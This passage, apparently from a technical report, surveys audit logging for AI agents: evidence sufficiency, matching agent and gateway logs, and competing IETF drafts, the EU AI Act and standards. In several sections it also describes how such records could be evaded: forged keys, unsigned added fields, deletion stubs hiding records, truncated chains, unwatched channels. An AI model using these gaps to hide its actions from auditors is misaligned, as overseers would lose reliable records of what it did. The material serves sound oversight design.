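Zhu and Chang separate coverage from sufficiency, which is whether the records contain enough detail to recompute a result. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two possible runs, $\phi_E$ the evidence kept from a run and $c$ the result, the evidence is sufficient when

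$$\phi_E(\tau_1) = \phi_E(\tau_2) \implies c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2)$$

Two runs with different results must never leave the same evidence. The firm's email log fails this condition because two different sequences of events in March can produce the same log. In the study, transcripts together with final outcomes were sufficient for none of the twelve kinds of claim, because they left out details such as the buyer's private valuation. The full receipts, which use canonical JSON under JCS, were sufficient for all twelve. They took up 9.9 kilobytes per sale and added about 0.02% to the time the model needed.

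Because one operator held all the signing keys, this test doesn't show that the method can restrain a dishonest operator. A run that never received a ticket would also go undetected. Keita and Homan's recorder for research results has the same limitation. It registers every run it observes, including failed ones, but a researcher can still run an experiment without it.

An office agent has no list of the emails it will send next month, but its guard could number each permission it issues. The auditor would then expect every number to lead to a result, an error or a cancellation. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating agent systems, similarly numbers the records on each channel it watches, so a missing record leaves a gap. Neither method reveals an action on a channel that nobody watches.

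### Matching two writers' records

An auditor comparing an agent's log with a gateway's has to know which entries describe the same action. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, tried to match such entries over 93 days with four coding agents. The two sources shared no request number, so the researchers used time, model name and token count, a measure of the text's length. They haven't measured how often this method pairs the wrong entries.

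Model names were unreliable. For the same 60 requests, the agent's transcript recorded Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the gateway recorded MiniMax-M2.7, because the gateway had redirected the requests and the redirect wasn't visible to the agent. A rule requiring the names to agree would leave all 60 requests unmatched.

*ExecWeave* (2026) links an agent's commands to the processes that ran on the machine. It looks for a process with a matching program name or arguments within three seconds, makes a link only if exactly one candidate remains, and labels that link as inferred. This is sensible for debugging, but an inferred link is weak evidence that an agent broke a rule.

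A shared identifier removes most of the guesswork. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial company that had logged its agents' tool calls but couldn't connect them to its customer checks. After it required every call to carry the case number, its auditors could reconstruct all the calls for any case. The company had to change every tool to accept the number.

An identifier alone doesn't show that two entries agree. An agent could reuse one number for two emails, or the gateway could receive a different attachment from the one in the log. The auditor therefore has to compare the arguments as well, and the writers may see them in different forms. The agent's log contains the filename `q3-report.pdf`, while the gateway sees an encoded block of text. A digest of the whole tool call is useless here because the gateway never receives the call. The common form has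 to use details that both can observe, such as:

```json
{"attachment_sha256":"<digest of the decoded file>","id":"tx-7","to":"dana@example.com"}
```

P-7 works in the March case because it names the recipient and the attachment's digest, both of which the gateway can determine for itself.

Small differences in form also caused errors when Dai and colleagues compared two records of the same messages. One runtime removed line endings that the ledger kept, so an exact comparison missed four altered tool outputs. Another shortened long outputs and repaired malformed JSON in some tool calls. A third stored its messages in a database, and the exported text had each message escaped twice. Searching that text directly made 7 to 36 messages appear missing from each unaltered record and detected only three of eight real omissions. After the researchers decoded the text, the false findings disappeared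 and they detected all eight omissions.

Even when the forms agree, an unmatched entry still needs an explanation. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the gateway had no record of 98.7% of the agents' 6,775 requests because the agents had made them through subscription accounts, which bypassed the gateway. An auditor who doesn't know which routes the gateway covers could mistake this gap for a huge loss of records or dismiss a real deletion as subscription traffic.

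## Draft record formats and logging rules

An auditor could match an agent's log with a mail gateway's more easily if both used the same record format. No standard format exists yet, but in 2026 several engineers sent proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sahu's draft on action receipts cites seven others. Lawmakers and standards bodies have written rules on logging for AI systems, but these rules mostly leave the record format open.

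### Three individual drafts

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general agent log in which each record has twelve required fields. Sahu's Agent Action Receipts have seven required fields, and a verifier can check the receipts offline. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) defines the `evidence.action` record type, which should let an outsider repeat every check using only the records and a public key.

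These drafts have no official standing, because anyone may submit one. The IETF posts a notice of this on its pages for individual drafts. For example, the notice for *Securing service-to-service traffic by WIMSE Token* (Liu, Wang and Yi, 2024), an unrelated proposal, reads "not endorsed by the IETF and has no formal standing". Sharif's text gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the first version listed none. Drafts expire after six months, so all three will lapse by February 19, 2027 unless their authors renew them.

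| | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Action Receipts | evidence.action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 01, August 19, 2026 | 00, August 16, 2026 | 00, July 2026 |
| Signature | Optional (ECDSA) | Required (Ed25519) | Required (Ed25519) |
| The signature covers | The record without its signature, in JCS form | Up to seven named fields, in a fixed order | The record without its signature, in JCS form |
| The chain digest covers | The whole previous record, in JCS form | The exact bytes of the previous line | The previous record without its signature, in JCS form |
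| A call's arguments appear as | A digest of the "serialized parameters" | Any JSON value the company chooses | A digest of their JCS form |

JCS is the canonical form for JSON from RFC 8785, and ECDSA and Ed25519 are two kinds of signature. All three drafts use SHA-256 for the chain, but on different bytes. Let $r$ be the previous record, $r^-$ the same record without its signature, and $b(r)$ the exact bytes of its line in the log file. The next record then contains one of these digests:

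$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Agent Audit Trail:} \quad & \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(r)) \\
\text{Agent Action Receipts:} \quad & \mathrm{SHA256}(b(r)) \\
\text{evidence.action:} \quad & \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(r^-))
\end{aligned}$$

Msebenzi leaves the signature out of the digest so that re-encoding the same signature doesn't break the chain. Sharif includes it. ECDSA normally uses a fresh random number for each signature, so signing an old record again would change its digest and break the link to the next record. Ed25519 avoids this problem because it always gives the same signature for the same key and bytes.

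### One email, different digests

Suppose two honest programs record the email to Dana, one by Sahu's rules and one by Msebenzi's. If the email is the first entry in the log, Sahu's program might sign these bytes, shown here with breaks to fit the page:

```json
{"step_id":"7","action_id":"send_email","params":{"attachment":"q3-report.pdf",
"subject":"Quarterly report","to":"dana@example.com"},
"success":true,"ts_ms":1793714531000}
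```

Msebenzi's program would compute a digest of the arguments and put it in a short description of the request:

```json
{"args_hash":"sha256:<digest>","class":"tool_call","tool":"send_email"}
```

The digest of this description is the record's "request commitment". It doesn't match the digest of Sahu's text, although both programs described the email correctly. A program that followed Sharif would write a third text containing a random ID, so even two programs that followed Sharif would get different digests for the whole record.

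The drafts can also represent the same value differently. Sharif writes the time as `2026-11-03T14:02:11Z`, whereas Sahu counts milliseconds since 1970. JCS writes $10^{30}$ as `1e+30`, but Sahu forbids exponents, so a receipt would contain a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Inside `params`, Sahu sorts keys by Unicode code points rather than UTF-16 code units, so the emoji and the Hebrew letter that JCS sorts in an unexpected order would appear in the opposite order. Sahu advises against using such characters in keys for now.

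Two programs can follow the same draft and still record the same action differently. Sharif's draft requires a digest of the parameters sent to the tool but doesn't specify how to serialize them first, so one program may keep the spaces and another remove them, which gives different digests. Requiring JCS there, as the draft already does for whole records, would fix this. In Msebenzi's draft, an MCP call has a different class from an ordinary tool call and also identifies the server, so two recorders that classify Dana's email differently would compute different request commitments for it.

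The digest of the arguments alone is more useful for comparing records. A program that followed Sharif and chose JCS would get the same digest as Msebenzi's, apart from the `sha256:` prefix. An auditor could also compute that digest from Sahu's receipt if it contained the full arguments, but Sahu recommends recording digests instead of sensitive content and doesn't say how to compute them.

### A chain over exact bytes

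Checking Sahu's chain doesn't require a canonicalizer. The verifier hashes the exact bytes of the previous line, without the line break, and compares the digest with the one in the next receipt. Two verifiers that write numbers differently will still get the same result. Sahu adds that hashing the exact bytes also covers extra fields, which a canonical digest might exclude. This is an advantage over formats that hash only known fields, but Sharif and Msebenzi both include extra fields in their chain digests.

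The drawback is that every copy of the log must keep each line unchanged. A database that parses JSON and writes it out again would break Sahu's chain, even if the data stayed the same. Sharif's chain would remain valid as long as the database kept every value.

Sahu's signatures still need canonicalization because the verifier rebuilds the signed bytes from the parsed fields. The fixed order comes from software already in use; Sahu reports that a commercial Mac program writes these receipts. Sahu leaves whether to use RFC 8785 throughout for a later version to decide.

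Sahu warns about non-integer numbers because programs can write the same binary fraction with different digits. The draft recommends using strings or whole numbers in a stated unit, such as cents instead of euros. Sharif's format has several fields that are likely to hold fractions, including a risk score between 0 and 1 and an estimated cost. JCS has an exact rule for writing such numbers, but each program has to implement it correctly.

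Another weakness is that Sahu lets a company add fields to a receipt and tells verifiers to leave them out of the signature check. Someone could add `"approved_by": "m.okafor"` to the latest receipt, and its signature would still be valid. The next receipt's signature covers the digest of the whole earlier line, so changing the extra field after that receipt exists breaks the chain. An auditor who receives one receipt on its own doesn't have that protection. A company that wants to record an approval should put it in `params`, which the signature covers.

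Each receipt also contains the public key for checking it. A forger could sign an invented log with a new key, and the log would be internally consistent. Sahu therefore requires the verifier to compare the key with one obtained separately from the log.

Sahu also warns that the last receipts can disappear undetected unless someone outside holds a checkpoint. Sahu's draft leaves checkpoints for a future version because some of the intended users work without a network. Msebenzi's draft defines a checkpoint but makes it optional, so someone could delete it along with the last records and leave a chain that still passes verification. This falls short of that draft's own requirement that any removal be detectable from the records alone. Sharif's sessions should end with a closing record, but if it is missing, the session might have crashed or someone might have deleted its end.

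### Linking a record to a request

Msebenzi's request commitment is meant to let an auditor check that the request a guard approved is the one the recorder received. For a shell command, it covers the working directory and the list of arguments. Keeping the arguments in a list avoids the collision that Zhou found in CATP's adapter. The commitment leaves out environment variables, which can change what a command does, so two requests with the same commitment may have different effects.

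The record also has a field for a reference to the guard's approval, but no working system uses it that way. Msebenzi reports that the reference program fills it with the record's own digest. This can't be literally true, because the digest is supposed to cover that field too, so the program must compute it in some other way.

Before computing any digest, a verifier must reject JSON with repeated keys or with numbers that double precision can't represent exactly. A canonicalizer often can't detect these problems. The reference program performs most of these checks but still accepts some numbers that are too large for double precision.

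Msebenzi distinguishes an "invalid" record, which failed a check against a known key, from an "unverifiable" one, to separate rewritten records from those whose key the verifier couldn't find. But the verifier checks the request commitment before the signature and stops at the first failure. If someone edits the digest of an email's arguments, the commitment no longer matches and the verdict is "unverifiable", the same as for a missing key. A user therefore needs the detailed reason as well as the verdict, and the draft permits verifiers to report that reason.

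### Recording before the action and deleting afterwards

Sharif's first version allowed a log to be written entirely after the event, which is weak evidence that a guard stopped anything. The second version adds a field that shows whether a record was made before, during or after execution. A decision to deny an action must have a record from before execution. In high-risk systems, any payment or change outside the agent must also have one, followed by a second record of the result.

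The phase is self-reported by the program that wrote the record, so an outside timestamp would help confirm it. If a timestamping service dated the permission at 14:02:09 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 14:02:11, the permission existed first, as long as the two clocks were accurate enough.

When someone asks for their data to be erased, Sharif's log replaces the record with a stub called a tombstone. The tombstone's digest differs from the original record's, so the next record no longer matches it. The tombstone also stores the original record's digest to explain the mismatch. The deletion rules allow a verifier to accept this mismatch, but the verification steps require the verifier to treat every mismatch as tampering. Two honest verifiers could therefore disagree about whether a lawful deletion is tampering.

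An operator could also use a stub to hide an embarrassing record. The stub keeps the original signature, which doesn't match its new content, so nothing in it proves that anyone requested the deletion. A new signature from whoever authorized the deletion would at least identify the person responsible.

Sharif recommends keeping a digest of the deleted content, arguing that nobody can reverse the digest. But if an action is short, someone could guess its content from the digest, just as they could guess an email address from its plain digest.

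### AIMS, the working-group draft

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to identify agents and control their access with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use an account without its password. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted the draft and replaced it in September with AI Identity Management System, or AIMS. Adoption gives it more weight than the three individual drafts, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

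AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven kinds of information. In the July wording, they are:

- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision
- the time and an identifier for the request
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

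Zhao and colleagues observe that this list doesn't include the arguments that set the action's effect. A record could show that the office agent asked to send an email at 14:02 and that the guard allowed it, without naming Dana. An email to a competitor would produce the same record except for the time and the request's identifier, so an auditor couldn't tell from either record alone who received the report. The auditor could use the identifier to find the recipient, but only if another system logged it.

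AIMS doesn't define a canonical form or prescribe a way to make records tamper-evident, so a company could use any of the three chains above. It is stricter about approvals. A confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization until the software ties it to a grant from the authorization server. The email `tx-23` in the March case lacked such a grant. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding the arguments to the minimum fields and tying each approval to those arguments. They also suggest that guidance name a second record writer, such as a gateway, for each kind of important action.

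*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) would fill part of the gap. Before sending a request, the system signs a record that commits to the request's canonical bytes. A second record contains the digest of the request it sent. Together, the records would reveal if the recipient changed between signing and sending. The document is a companion to AIMS's predecessor and is also an individual draft.

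### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. As Sahu notes, the Act doesn't prescribe a common record format that protects integrity. It doesn't prescribe a canonical form for records either.

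The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment of July 8, 2026, moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Sharif's August version still gives August 2, 2026 as the date for full application, so a company shouldn't use that date for planning.

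Whether Article 12 covers an agent depends on how the agent is used. It probably covers an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that emails quarterly reports.

### ISO, European standards and the Singapore Consensus

ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, is one of two formal standards that could add detail to the Act's general duty. It sets out an information model, a description of what logs should contain and how the parts relate. Sahu says it doesn't prescribe a common record format with integrity protection. On August 28, 2026, it reached stage 50.20, where national standards bodies vote on the final draft, so ISO may have published it since. Sharif's draft describes it as a standard for AI life cycles, so that draft's claims about compliance with it are unreliable.

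The European draft prEN 18229-1 also covers logging. It may matter more to companies in the EU, because the Act lets them presume compliance if they follow a European standard that the Commission has accepted for that purpose. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC listed it as "Under Approval" on September 29, 2026. Zhao and colleagues couldn't read either standard, and the title and status of prEN 18229-1 don't show whether it defines a canonical form.

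The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and has no legal force. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles, meaning that authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. The report recommends that developers log tool calls with their parameters, the results, and the agent's reasoning, and that companies deploying agents protect the logs against tampering. It doesn't specify a record format or a canonical form.

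The report also says that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct decisions. Its evidence for this is weak, because none of the passages it quotes from the EU Act, the OECD and Chinese guidance mentions tamper evidence.

A log that follows the Singapore principle would contain more content than Sharif and Sahu want. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records but lets a company keep them in a separate, restricted system. If the company loses or deletes that content, nobody can reconstruct the action from the log.
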